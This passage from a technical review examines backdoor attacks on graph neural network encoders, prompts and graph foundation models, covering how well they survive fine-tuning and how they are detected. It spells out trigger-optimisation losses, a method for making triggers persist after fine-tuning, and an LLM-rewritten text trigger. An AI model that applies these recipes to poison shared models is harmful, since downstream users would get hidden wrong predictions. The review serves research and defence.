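| No trigger nodes in the graph | 7.4% |

The attack works best when the trigger is always present in both views, so the mixed case isn't necessary. This also means that treating the trigger's edge the same way in both views, the counterpart of restricted cropping, would probably not protect a graph encoder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had expected the plain version to be weak, because an earlier attack that put a trigger on target-class images had worked much less well than attacks with false labels. The graph attack may work better because a trigger node sends a full message to its neighbour, whereas an image trigger is a small patch that a crop can miss.

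The 7.4% may not be the missing baseline for a clean encoder, though it looks like one. A clean classifier also makes all of those misclassifications, which suggests that the test nodes had no trigger either.

#### A very unusual trigger node

The attacker starts from a real node's features and may change up to 30% of them, or about 430 of the 1,433 word features in Cora. The attacker chooses the changes by training a surrogate encoder on the poisoned graph and adjusting the trigger to lower the contrastive loss.

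The table shows how much these changes affect the flipping rate when the victim uses GRACE. The flipping rate is the paper's term for the ASR excluding nodes that would have been classified as the target class even without an attack.

| Trigger node | Cora | CiteSeer | DBLP | BlogCatalog | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing node, unchanged | 18% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Random feature changes | 90% | 87% | 53% | 45% | 91% |
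| Optimised feature changes | 96% | 94% | 73% | 100% | 97% |

The attack mostly fails when the trigger is an ordinary node. Triggers made with random changes work on three of the five networks even though they weren't fitted to an encoder, so much of the attack's success seems to come from the poisoning itself. Counting the words in each paper would probably detect both random and fitted triggers.

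(The DBLP figures are doubtful. An ASR of 95.3% with a flipping rate of 73.3% implies that a clean classifier already assigned about 82% of the test nodes to the target class. With an accuracy of 82%, that is possible only if at least 64% of all nodes belong to that class, or if the test nodes were unrepresentative.)

The attacker doesn't need to know which contrastive method the victim uses. On Cora, the poisoning attack kept at least 95% of its ASR when the victim's method differed from the surrogate's. Two of the three methods tested, GRACE and GCA, use the loss above. The third, CCA-SSG, does not push different nodes apart, and the attack was weaker against it, with an ASR of 73% on Cora. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points with a GCN encoder and at most 1 point with a GAT encoder.

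#### Is this as strong as attacking the encoder?

GCBA's poisoning attack matches the ASR of attacks that alter an encoder, but it has been shown to work only in a narrower setting. The attacker must know a class that the later task will use and which nodes belong to it. The attacker also edits a whole network and republishes it, whereas PoisonedEncoder's attacker only adds images to someone else's collection. Finally, the tests use the same network for pretraining and the later task.

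A data-only attack that worked on a different network from the one used in pretraining would be a more serious threat. The papers on GCBA, CrossBA and GFM-BA do not test such an attack, or the pretraining counterpart of the basic Twitter attack, in which a contributor adds a few poisoned graphs to a large collection. Poisoning unlabelled graph data is not new. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 attack by Bojchevski and Günnemann on older embedding methods based on random walks, though it plants no backdoor.

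### Altering a finished encoder

GTA alters an encoder by means of two losses that compare embeddings instead of predicted labels. Let $f_{\theta_0}$ be the original encoder, $f_\theta$ the altered one and $D$ the attacker's labelled sample from the later task. $D_t$ contains the graphs in $D$ that belong to the target class, and $D_o$ contains the rest. With $m(G)$ the graph $G$ after the attacker has inserted its trigger,

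$$\ell_{\text{atk}}=\mathbb{E}_{G\in D_o,\,G'\in D_t}\lVert f_\theta(m(G))-f_\theta(G')\rVert_2,\qquad \ell_{\text{ret}}=\mathbb{E}_{G\in D}\lVert f_\theta(G)-f_{\theta_0}(G)\rVert_2.$$

Suppose a triggered molecule has the embedding (1, 1), and the attacker has two target-class molecules at (4, 5) and (4, 1). The distances to them are 5 and 3, so the attack loss, which is the average distance, is 4. Moving the triggered molecule to (4, 3), halfway between the two, lowers the loss to 2. Minimizing the loss therefore moves triggered graphs towards the middle of the target class, and almost any classifier that separates the classes well should give that region the target label.

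Xi and colleagues also tried GTA on an off-the-shelf encoder pretrained on 456,000 molecules from the ChEMBL database. Its training labels were the results of 1,310 kinds of biochemical assay, so the test is not evidence about contrastive pretraining in particular. The table compares GTA's ASRs on this encoder with those on encoders that Xi and colleagues pretrained themselves, on Toxicant for the AIDS task and on AIDS for the Toxicant task.

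| Attacker's share of the later task's data | AIDS, off-the-shelf | AIDS, own encoder | Toxicant, off-the-shelf | Toxicant, own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 94.4% | 91.4% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of "over 96.4%" is the Toxicant result with 1% of the data. Xi and colleagues conclude that encoders that transfer better to new tasks also tend to be more vulnerable. Their results support this only for the AIDS dataset, since the off-the-shelf encoder was slightly harder to attack on Toxicant with every amount of data.

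GTA needs very little data. A 0.2% sample of AIDS is four of its 2,000 molecules, and only one of them would belong to the target class if the sample had the same proportions as the dataset. A 0.2% sample of Toxicant is about 21 molecules. Clean accuracy on the off-the-shelf encoder fell by at most 1.5 points. The attacker can also retrain the encoder's original classifier after the attack so that the published model still reaches its advertised accuracy.

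GCBA's crafting attack has the same two aims but measures them with cosine similarity and uses a one-node trigger. It pulls the embeddings of triggered nodes towards those of a few target-class nodes while keeping clean nodes near their original embeddings. The trigger may change only 1% of the features, about 14 words on Cora. The attack lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 points on Cora and 5 to 6 on CiteSeer, which a user could notice by comparing the encoder's accuracy with the published figure. Allowing the trigger more changes reduced this loss, probably because the encoder then has to change less to distinguish triggered nodes from clean ones.

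### CrossBA: a target that needs no later task

GTA and GCBA both need examples of the target class. A company that publishes a malicious encoder for general use may have none, because it can't know who will download the encoder or for what purpose. CrossBA avoids the problem by using the trigger's own embedding as the target. Let $E$ be the encoder, $\Delta$ the trigger (three fully connected nodes), and $G\oplus\Delta$ the graph $G$ with the trigger attached. Averaged over the pretraining graphs, the backdoor loss is

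$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bdk}}=-\text{sim}\big(E(G\oplus\Delta),E(\Delta)\big)+\lambda\,\text{sim}\big(E(G\oplus\Delta),E(G)\big).$$

The first term makes the embedding of every triggered graph resemble that of the trigger alone. The second moves it away from the embedding of the same graph without the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this second term. The attacker first trains a clean encoder, then alternately adjusts the trigger's features and the encoder's weights. Further terms keep the altered encoder's embeddings of clean graphs close to the clean encoder's, and keep the trigger's features close to those of the node it attaches to.

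The encoder maps all triggered graphs to roughly the same region of its embedding space, so the later classifier will probably give them all the same label, but the attacker cannot choose which label. If a platform builds a fake-account detector on the encoder, the trigger may help a fraudster by making accounts look genuine, or it may make them look fake.

Lyu and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered inputs that go to the class "designated by the target embedding", whatever that class is. It therefore measures how consistently triggered inputs reach the same class, not whether the attacker can choose that class. The ASR was 90% to 100% when pretraining and the later task used differently distributed data from the same source. It was at least 87% across all five kinds of mismatch they tested between pretraining and the later task, including pretraining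 on product networks for a task on citation networks.

They also report that accuracy fell by at most 6 points. In some tests, however, the backdoored encoder was more accurate than the clean one, in one case by 16 points on CiteSeer. A backdoor is unlikely to improve an encoder that much. Users in these tests had only a few labelled examples, so the differences may largely reflect which examples they had or random variation in training.

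CrossBA did much better than two versions of GCBA that aim for the centre of a cluster of pretraining embeddings. On Cora, one of them had an ASR of zero and lowered accuracy from 65% to 18%. But GCBA was designed for an attacker who has examples of the target class, and Lyu and colleagues had to remove that advantage to make the comparison.

### GFM-BA: many targets and trial queries

GFM-BA is designed to let the attacker choose the label without any examples from the later task. It attacks graph foundation models, which are encoders pretrained on graphs from several domains and then adapted to new ones. It uses 500 target embeddings, called prototypes, instead of one. The aim is for every class in any later task to contain at least one prototype.

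It selects them from the embeddings of the pretraining nodes by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from its nearest chosen point. For example, if the embeddings lay on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, sampling that started at 0 would add 10 and then 2. The chosen points cover the whole range, but the method also favours outliers, which may not be typical of any class.

A small network then generates the triggers. It takes the features $x_i$ of target node $i$ and a prototype $e_j$ as input and produces one feature vector, which all three nodes of a fully connected trigger share. The training objective favors triggers that bring the node's embedding close to $e_j$ and whose features resemble $x_i$. Another term in the objective is meant to keep the trigger working if the user later fine-tunes the encoder.

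Once a model is in use, the attacker attaches triggers for different prototypes and watches how the model responds. Luo and colleagues give the example of publishing dummy papers that cite a target paper and then checking a public ranking. They say a few trials are enough but do not report how many their tests used. With ten equally likely classes, a prototype chosen at random would land in the desired class one time in ten, and a set of 20 trials would still miss that class 12% of the time. On a real platform, each trial also requires attaching new nodes and waiting for visible feedback.

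Their theory gives little basis for estimating how many trials an attacker would need. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that farthest-point sampling is likely to cover more classes when the classes are farther apart. But the proof is about classes in the data being sampled, and the later task has its own classes.

#### Results

Luo and colleagues pretrained three graph foundation models on four of five datasets at a time and adapted them to the fifth with five labelled nodes per class. Two of the datasets, Photo and Computers, are networks that link products customers often buy together. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) when the attacker chooses the label.

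| | Cora | CiteSeer | Pubmed | Photo | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFM-BA on GCOPE | 90% | 89% | 100% | 85% | 79% |
| GFM-BA on MDGPT | 97% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 93% |
| GFM-BA on SAMGPT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CrossBA, highest of the three | 14% | 17% | 33% | 12% | 9% |

CrossBA's figures are low because each is its ASR for an uncontrolled label divided by the number of classes in the dataset. On Pubmed, which has three classes, all triggered nodes went to one class, so CrossBA scored a third of 100%. An attack that always produces the same label can't score higher in this test. When any consistent label counted as success, CrossBA reached 74% to 100% and GFM-BA 93% to 100%, so the gap was much smaller.

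Ordinary misclassification is unlikely to explain GFM-BA's attack success rates, even though the victim models were fairly inaccurate. On Cora, GCOPE misclassified 39% of clean nodes, but if those errors were spread evenly over the six wrong labels, each label would receive only about 6% of the nodes.

### Does GFM-BA plant a backdoor?

Luo and colleagues give their attacker full control of pretraining and formally define the attack as including a compromised encoder. But their method keeps the encoder's weights frozen and produces only a trigger generator, which the attacker keeps. The victim therefore downloads the same encoder that an honest provider would have published. The paper describes the attack as using "latent backdoor logic" already present in the encoder.

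GFM-BA does not plant a backdoor, if a backdoor is a behaviour that the attacker has made the model learn. It is closer to an evasion attack with a trained generator, such as G-NIA, except that the attacker prepares it before knowing the later task. Every ASR that Luo and colleagues report for GFM-BA in the table above comes from an attack on an unmodified encoder. The method preserves clean accuracy, which Luo and colleagues count as a strength, because it leaves the encoder unchanged.

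They say CrossBA "degenerates" into an evasion attack because its attacker can't choose the label. Classifying the attacks by whether they alter the encoder gives the opposite result, since CrossBA alters it and GFM-BA does not. Control over the label matters a great deal to the attacker, but users who download an encoder need to know whether anyone has tampered with it, and they can't tell that from whether the attacker controls the label.

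GCBA's natural backdoor attack also leaves the encoder unchanged, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues are explicit about this. The attacker has the encoder and a few target-class nodes, and optimises only the trigger. Their results for GRACE on Cora allow a comparison of all three GCBA attacks:

| | Changed before use | Features the trigger may change | ASR | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Pretraining data | about 430 | 96.2% | 0.2 points |
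| Crafting | Encoder | about 14 | 96.3% | 8.8 points |
| Natural backdoor | Nothing | about 215 | 98.5% | None |

The natural backdoor, which leaves the encoder unchanged, has the highest attack success rate (ASR), so a high ASR alone is not evidence that an attacker has planted a backdoor. Altering the encoder seems mainly to allow a less conspicuous trigger. The natural backdoor needs extreme features because a single new node has little weight among many neighbours. On BlogCatalog, a network of blog users, it caused 130 of 143 users with 40 to 50 neighbours to be classified as the target class when the trigger could change 15% of the features, but only 81 when it could change 4%.

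(Zhang, Chen and colleagues repeated all their tests with GAT instead of GCN. Three of the nine rows of GAT results, including two of the three for the natural backdoor, are identical to the GCN rows, which looks like a copying error.)

GFM-BA's attacker has full control of pretraining, and so has the encoder's weights and the pretraining graphs. Anyone can obtain both when a provider publishes an encoder trained on public datasets. A user who fully trusts the provider, verifies the file's checksum and audits the pretraining data would still be exposed to GFM-BA and to GCBA's natural backdoor.

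## What remains of a backdoor after fine-tuning

When an attacker poisons the final training set, the owner deploys the model trained on it. After a pretraining attack, the user first fine-tunes the encoder on clean data for a new task. This extra training can weaken or erase the backdoor, an effect researchers call backdoor forgetting.

### Which weights move

How much a user can disturb a backdoor depends on what they train. The table gives the number of weights for a two-layer GCN with 128 numbers per node vector that sorts Cora's papers into seven subjects.

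| What the user trains | Weights that move | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| A new classifier | 896 | Fixed |
| A prompt, as a single vector | 128 | Fixed |
| The encoder and a classifier | About 200,000 | Changes |

If fine-tuning trains a new classifier but leaves the encoder fixed, a triggered node keeps its position in the embedding space. The trigger stops working only if the new classifier assigns that position to another class. This is unlikely if the attacker has moved triggered nodes to the middle of the target class, as GTA tries to do.

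A prompt also leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, but it changes the encoder's input or output. GraphPrompt multiplies each node's vector by a learned vector before pooling, while All-in-one attaches a small graph of learned nodes to the input. Lyu and colleagues argue that prompts help a backdoor carry over to a new task, because a good prompt makes the new data resemble the pretraining data on which the attacker tuned the trigger. They prove an upper bound on the backdoor's loss, and this bound falls as triggered graphs from the pretraining data and the new data become more alike. However, a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, and users choose prompts that work on clean graphs, not triggered ones.

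Training the whole encoder can weaken a backdoor even if the clean data never contain the trigger. In the two-input model used earlier to explain clean-label attacks, the score for "genuine" is $wx+vz$, where $x$ is −1 for a typical fake account and $z$ is 1 if the trigger is present. Three training steps on relabelled fake accounts gave $v=2.22$ with $w=2$, just enough for a triggered fake account to pass as genuine. If the user then trains on clean accounts, which lack the trigger, the gradient on $v$ is zero and $v$ stays at 2.22. But $w$ keeps growing, because a larger $w$ makes the model more confident about clean accounts. After three steps $w$ reaches 2.32 and the triggered account's score is −0.10, so the model classifies it as fake again. If the attacker had raised $v$ to 4, reversing the classification would have taken 49 steps.

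In a real encoder, the trigger's nodes pass through the same weights as all other nodes, so fine-tuning on clean data can also change the trigger's effect directly.

### Triggers that tolerate changed weights

Luo and colleagues measured how much an encoder's weights change during fine-tuning. They pretrained a two-layer GCN on four networks and fine-tuned it on Cora for 500 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.001. Most weights barely changed, while a few changed a lot. Their attack, GFM-BA, searches for triggers that do not depend on those few weights.

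The attack leaves the encoder unchanged, although it is described as anchoring the backdoor to stable weights. Whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning therefore depends on whether triggers fitted to the published encoder still work on the user's fine-tuned copy.

The attacker doesn't know the user's data, so GFM-BA blends pairs of pretraining graphs in equal parts as a substitute. It then gives each weight $\theta_k$ a sensitivity score

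$$I(\theta_k)=\big(g_k\theta_k-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_k H_k\Theta\big)^2,$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the pretraining loss on the blended graphs, $H_k$ is the matching row of second derivatives, and $\Theta$ contains all the weights. GFM-BA makes five copies of the encoder and adds random noise to the highest-scoring weights, typically about 10% of each weight's size. The trigger generator learns to keep both the average and the variance of the attack loss low across the copies. For example, a trigger that reaches similarities to its target embedding of 0.9 on four copies and 0.4 on the fifth has the same average as one that reaches 0.8 on all five. The generator prefers the second trigger because its variance is zero instead of 0.04.

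The score comes from research on pruning, where it estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were removed, not how far the weight will move. Without the second-derivative term, a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.01. A weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.000025, although plain gradient descent would move the second weight ten times as far.

The paper's supporting proposition adds little because it is true by definition. Its premise is that a weight change leaves the output for some input almost unaffected, and its conclusion is that such an input exists. The proposition does not show that fine-tuning produces such weight changes.

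#### Results for GFM-BA and CrossBA

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders of two graph foundation models, SAMGPT and MDGPT, at a learning rate of 0.001. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after fine-tuning, counting any consistent label as a success. The two GCBA rows show the adapted versions that target a cluster centre, chosen either at random or for its distance from the others.

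| | Cora | Photo | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMGPT, GCBA (random) | 61.7% → 52.2% | 52.0% → 38.8% | 66.6% → 28.8% |
| SAMGPT, GCBA (distant) | 61.4% → 54.6% | 57.4% → 44.4% | 68.0% → 40.6% |
| SAMGPT, CrossBA | 95.2% → 90.5% | 96.8% → 87.4% | 92.0% → 91.4% |
| SAMGPT, GFM-BA | 100% → 98.7% | 100% → 96.0% | 100% → 98.6% |
| MDGPT, CrossBA | 95.1% → 93.8% | 82.6% → 78.0% | 82.0% → 79.6% |
| MDGPT, GFM-BA | 100% → 99.3% | 98.4% → 97.8% | 99.2% → 98.4% |

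(For GCBA on Computers, the paper reports drops of only 6.6 and 5.6 points. It appears to have subtracted from the results for a different model, GCOPE. Using the SAMGPT results, the drops are 38 and 27 points.)

Fine-tuning lowered GFM-BA's attack success rate (ASR) by at most 4 points, but CrossBA, which has no persistence method, also kept most of its success. CrossBA's ASR after fine-tuning had standard deviations of 8 to 17 points over five runs, in each case larger than the drop, so the table is weak evidence that fine-tuning weakens CrossBA. Photo and Computers have only 100 test nodes each, so one point is one node. Removing the persistence method in an ablation lowered GFM-BA's ASR after fine-tuning on Photo and Computers with SAMGPT, which is more direct evidence that the method helps.

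The test was probably mild. The user had only 35 labelled nodes on Cora, and the paper does not give the length of fine-tuning for this experiment. Luo and colleagues also left out GCOPE, although they describe it as a model that users adapt by fine-tuning.

More importantly, the test didn't measure whether the attacker could still choose the label, and that ability is GFM-BA's main advantage over CrossBA. Fine-tuning could move all triggered nodes from the chosen class to another without lowering this ASR.

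### Prompts that contain the backdoor

A user may download the prompt as well as the encoder. In *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume that the encoder comes from a trustworthy provider and stays fixed, while the attacker publishes a prompt and a classifier. The attacker trains both on a private poisoned graph, so nobody else sees the poisoned nodes and the attacker can use as many as they like.

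Their attack, TGPA, first trains a clean prompt and classifier. It then alternates between training a trigger generator and retraining the prompt and classifier on clean and triggered nodes. To prepare the prompt $p$ for later changes, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_c(p)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\leq\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_b(p+\delta).$$

The first term is the loss on clean nodes. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the backdoor's loss after the most damaging change $\delta$ to the prompt within a distance $\epsilon$. GFM-BA instead tests its triggers against random changes.

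The table gives the ASR for GraphPrompt on a GCN. The last two rows use GTA's trigger generator, with the encoder and prompt fixed and only the classifier trained on poisoned data.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGPA, before fine-tuning | 91.3% | 94.2% | 88.3% |
| TGPA, classifier fine-tuned | 76.3% | 78.1% | 74.6% |
| TGPA without the protective term, classifier fine-tuned | 41.0% | 45.2% | 37.6% |
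| GTA's triggers, before fine-tuning | 28.8% | 39.4% | 21.2% |
| GTA's triggers, classifier fine-tuned | 16.4% | 24.2% | 26.2% |

TGPA's attack success rate fell by 14 to 16 points in Lin and colleagues' figures, although they say it fell by less than 5%. The protective term still made a difference of 33 to 37 points. The GTA rows don't show how long GTA's original backdoor would last, because the original attack alters the encoder and the version used here can't.

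The protective term prepares the prompt for changes to the prompt itself, but it helped most when the classifier changed. On Cora, fine-tuning only the prompt lowered the attack success rate from 91.3% to 89.7% with the protective term and from 88.6% to 85.4% without it.

One possible reason is that GraphPrompt's classifier has no weights of its own. It combines the vectors of each class's labelled nodes into a class centre and assigns a new node to the most similar centre. Fine-tuning the classifier means adding clean nodes, which moves the centres. If a triggered node has a similarity of 0.9 to the target centre and 0.5 to the next one, it can stay in the target class despite a fairly large shift in the prompt or the centres. With similarities of 0.70 and 0.65, the same shift could move it to another class. Training against the worst change to the prompt probably creates the larger margin.

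Some of the results are hard to explain. Fine-tuning lowered the unpoisoned model's accuracy on Cora from 73.7% to 67.6%, so a user who compared the two versions would have kept the original. When users combined the attacker's prompt with a classifier they had trained themselves, the ASR was 81% to 87.5%, higher than when they fine-tuned the attacker's classifier. One would expect the opposite. (The Cora results for all four comparison attacks have the same ASRs in both tests, which looks like a copying error.)

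### A second trigger in the text

Some graph foundation models also contain a language model. In GraphCLIP, each node is a text, such as a paper's abstract, which a language model converts into features. To classify a node, GraphCLIP embeds a written description of each class and chooses the class whose embedding is most similar to the node's. The user has no classifier to train and instead adapts the model by learning a prompt vector, which GraphCLIP adds to every node's features.

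*Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can edit a node's text but not its features. Its attack, DTGBA, therefore combines two triggers. A large language model slightly rewrites the node's text to suggest the target class, and a small network selects one or three existing texts to attach as new nodes. The attacker trains the prompt to respond to this combination, then publishes the prompt. With five labelled examples per class on Cora, the attack success rate was 94% with three attached nodes and 84% with one.

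The prompt was then fine-tuned on ten new clean examples per class. A more robust version of the attack, DTGBA++, adds random noise to the prompt during the attacker's training and trains on graphs with some nodes and edges deleted. The table gives the ASR before and after fine-tuning, with DTGBA++ at the highest noise limit tested.

| | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| GTA's triggers | 67.7% → 17.0% | 65.4% → 4.6% |
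| UGBA's triggers | 68.9% → 16.2% | 66.9% → 4.6% |
| DTGBA | 92.9% → 55.7% | 95.3% → 49.9% |
| DTGBA++ | 98.6% → 72.8% | 99.7% → 89.5% |

Fine-tuning on about 70 clean examples for Cora and 60 for CiteSeer removed 40% to 48% of DTGBA's success. Users also have a good reason to fine-tune, since it raised accuracy with the DTGBA prompt from 68% to 74% on Cora and from 72% to 73% on CiteSeer.

Some of the remaining ASR may not be due to the backdoor. In another experiment, Xue and colleagues gave the rewritten texts to a classifier trained on clean text, and it assigned up to 39% of them to the target class on Cora and up to 14% on CiteSeer. The rewritten text alone may therefore account for a good part of the 55.7% on Cora. Testing the same triggered inputs with a clean prompt would show how much, but the fine-tuning results don't include this baseline.

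### Fine-tuning a model that generates graphs

*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* tests a backdoor in DiGress, which generates molecules from random noise. It learns by gradually scrambling real molecules into noise and then reversing the process. The attacker fine-tunes a public model on clean molecules and on molecules that contain a trigger, such as three oxygen atoms joined by triple bonds. During this training, the attacker scrambles the molecules with the trigger into a different distribution of noise than the clean ones. The attacker later controls the noise from which the model starts. Starting from the trigger's noise distribution should produce an invalid molecule, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these outputs that are invalid.

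With 5% of the training graphs poisoned, fine-tuning on clean graphs for up to 100 epochs lowered the attack success rate by at most 8 percentage points. The largest drop, from 90% to 82%, was on MOSES, a set of drug-like molecules. The unattacked model generated 17% invalid molecules on MOSES, far below 82%.

The clean graphs came from the original training data, so the model probably already fit them well, and fine-tuning on them changed its weights little. Adding noise also turns the clean molecules into samples from the first noise distribution, so fine-tuning on them may do little to train the model to start from the second one.

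The attack needs control over the training procedure. When the attacker inserted the trigger once and let the normal scrambling change it, instead of restoring it at every step, the ASR was at most 5%. (This figure is puzzling, because it is lower than the unattacked model's usual share of invalid molecules on MOSES.)

### How hard were the tests?

Fine-tuning on 35 labelled Cora nodes hardly affected GFM-BA, while retraining the prompt on 70 Cora examples greatly weakened DTGBA, which stores its backdoor in that prompt. GFM-BA instead relies on ordinary behaviour of the encoder that the user may want to keep. Because the attacks differ in this way, measuring the effect of the number of examples would require varying it for a single attack.

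The length of fine-tuning could matter just as much. The ASR for DiGress dropped most on MOSES, where it was still 90% after 20 epochs, then 88% after 50 and 82% after 100. It was falling faster towards the end, so the result at 100 epochs is not evidence that the backdoor would survive much longer training.

The pretraining data was often similar to the data for the new task. GFM-BA's encoder for Cora had already trained on two other citation networks, and its encoder for Photo on another network of Amazon products. Lyu and colleagues tested CrossBA across larger differences but kept the encoder fixed, so their results show whether a backdoor carries over to a new task but not whether fine-tuning the encoder erases it.

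Changing the dataset weakened DTGBA's backdoor less than retraining the prompt did. Without further training, a prompt trained on Cora had an ASR of 98.5% on Cora and 89.0% on CiteSeer, and one trained on CiteSeer had an ASR of 95.8% on CiteSeer and 86.6% on Cora. These drops are about 9 points, compared with 37 to 45 points for retraining on the same dataset. The two datasets used the same set of labels in this test, which made the transfer easier. A real user might also both change the dataset and retrain the prompt.

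TGPA also reached an ASR of at least 82% when the encoder was trained on Pubmed and the task came from Cora or CiteSeer. However, its attacker trains the prompt on the user's dataset, after the change of domain.

These fine-tuning tests do not show whether a backdoor would survive if the attacker could only add poisoned graphs to a pretraining collection. That attacker can't add noise to the encoder's weights or prepare a prompt for later changes. The backdoor would have to form during ordinary pretraining, among many clean graphs, and then survive the user's adaptation. GCBA's poisoning attack shows only that a backdoor can form during pretraining on a single network.

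A fuller test would involve poisoning a small share of a collection from several domains, pretraining an encoder on it, and fine-tuning the encoder on a new domain with increasing amounts of clean data. It would also need a control in which the same triggers are applied to an encoder pretrained without poison and fine-tuned in the same way. Otherwise, a high ASR could come from the kind of natural weakness that GFM-BA exploits.

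## Detecting and removing poisoned graphs

Fine-tuning sometimes erases a backdoor by accident. A model's owner can also defend against backdoors deliberately by inspecting or changing the training data, limiting what the model learns from suspicious samples, examining the finished model, or checking each test input. Some of these defences need samples known to be clean, which the owner may not have.

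### Explanations of training graphs

A simple check is to search the training graphs for unusually dense subgraphs. According to *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, this search had a detection rate of at most 13% against Zhang and colleagues' random triggers.

GNNExplainer is meant to identify the part of a graph most important to a prediction. In a poisoned graph, that part should be the trigger, but the explanation doesn't always contain all of it. The explanation for one molecule included all six trigger edges, while the explanation for a graph from another dataset missed most of them. The paper therefore takes a less direct approach and measures seven properties of the graph, the explanation and the search that produced it.

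| Metric | What it measures | Expected in a poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | The highest class probability when the model sees only the explanation | Higher |
| Explainability score | How much the prediction depends on the explanation | Higher |
| Connectivity | How densely edges join the explanation's nodes | Higher |
| Degree variance | How much the number of edges varies between nodes | Higher |
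| Subgraph degree variance | The same, within the explanation | Higher |
| Elbow | The step at which the explainer's loss falls fastest | Earlier, but later for small triggers |
| Curvature | How much of the loss has gone by that step | Higher, but lower for small triggers |

The explainability score compares three predictions. Let $p$ be the model's class probabilities for the full graph, $p^S$ those for the explanation alone and $p^C$ those for the rest of the graph. With $d$ the distance from the label $y$, the score is

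$$\text{ES}=|d(p,y)-d(p^C,y)|-|d(p,y)-d(p^S,y)|.$$

In an example with two classes, a model gives a poisoned graph's label a probability of 0.95. If the probability is 0.30 with the explanation removed and 0.90 with the explanation alone, the score is 0.85. For a clean graph, if the corresponding probabilities are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, the score is −0.21.

The owner computes all seven metrics on 50 clean graphs and sets each threshold so that a quarter of those graphs exceed it. The owner then treats a training graph as poisoned if it exceeds a minimum number of thresholds, which the paper recommends setting to two. Detection was almost as good with 20 clean graphs.

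The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged graphs that are poisoned with the share of poisoned graphs that the method flags. The highest score on any dataset is 0.91, but the averages at the recommended setting are lower. The last column estimates the score from flagging every graph.

| Attack | Average F1 | F1 if every graph is flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 0.79 | 0.64 |
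| Random subgraph, correct labels | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Motif | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| TRAP | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Least important nodes | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adaptive | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The estimates come from the paper's accuracy figures. When a graph must exceed all seven thresholds to be flagged, the method flags almost nothing, so its accuracy is close to the share of clean graphs. This accuracy was 53% for random subgraphs and 13% for the clean-label attack. The paper reports poisoning 20% of the training data, but these figures suggest that about half of the test graphs were poisoned in the first case and nearly nine in ten in the second. Flagging every graph would score well when nearly all of them are poisoned, so the clean-label result is not evidence that the method works.

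False alarms would be a bigger problem at realistic poisoning rates. Zhang and colleagues' Twitter attack poisons 49 of 987 training graphs, leaving 938 clean ones. Each metric flags about a quarter of clean graphs by design. If the seven metrics were independent, 56% of clean graphs would exceed at least two thresholds, which is about 520 false alarms. If the metrics always agreed, there would still be about 235. An owner could use the method to choose graphs for manual review, but deleting everything it flags would discard much of the clean data.

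### Merging nodes and deleting edges

Graph reduction shrinks a large graph so that training needs less memory. Coarsening merges groups of nodes, combines their features and gives each merged node the group's most common label. Sparsification keeps the nodes and deletes edges. Either method could break a trigger without using clean data or searching for the trigger.

Zhu, Mandulak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Graph Reduction Against GNN Backdoor*, tested both on node classification, with triggers attached to 5% of the nodes. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and, in brackets, the clean accuracy, each averaged over three types of GNN.

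| Reduction | Attack and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsening to 30% of nodes | UGBA, Pubmed | 83% (86%) | 57% (84%) |
| Coarsening to 30% of nodes | GTA, Pubmed | 86% (85%) | 44% (83%) |
| Coarsening to 30% of nodes | UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 73% (64%) | 28% (61%) |
| Sparsification to 30% of edges | UGBA, Pubmed | 83% (86%) | 58% (85%) |
| Sparsification to 30% of edges | GTA, Pubmed | 86% (85%) | 98% (84%) |
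| Sparsification to 70% of edges | UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 73% (64%) | 90% (61%) |

Coarsening weakened the attacks, but many still worked, and it protected some models more than others. When Zhu and colleagues reduced Pubmed to 70% of its nodes, UGBA's ASR fell from 81% to 49% on GraphSAGE but only from 86% to 81% on a GCN.

Sparsification sometimes made the attack stronger, even though it cut most triggers off from their hosts. On OGB-arxiv, removing 30% of the edges disconnected 83% of UGBA's triggers. But the attack had poisoned 5% of the network, or about 8,500 nodes, so more than 1,400 of them would still have had a connected trigger. Dai and colleagues needed only 160 poisoned nodes to reach an attack success rate of 97%.

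The surviving triggers also have more weight in their hosts' averages, because sparsification removes real neighbours too. (It is unclear why UGBA reached only 73% here before reduction, with so many more poisoned nodes than in the original tests.)

### Limiting what the model learns

Some defences let the model train on the poisoned data and use its behaviour to find the poisoned samples. ABL, developed for images, assumes that a model learns a backdoor faster than ordinary classes. It isolates the samples that the model fits unusually early, then trains the model to unlearn them.

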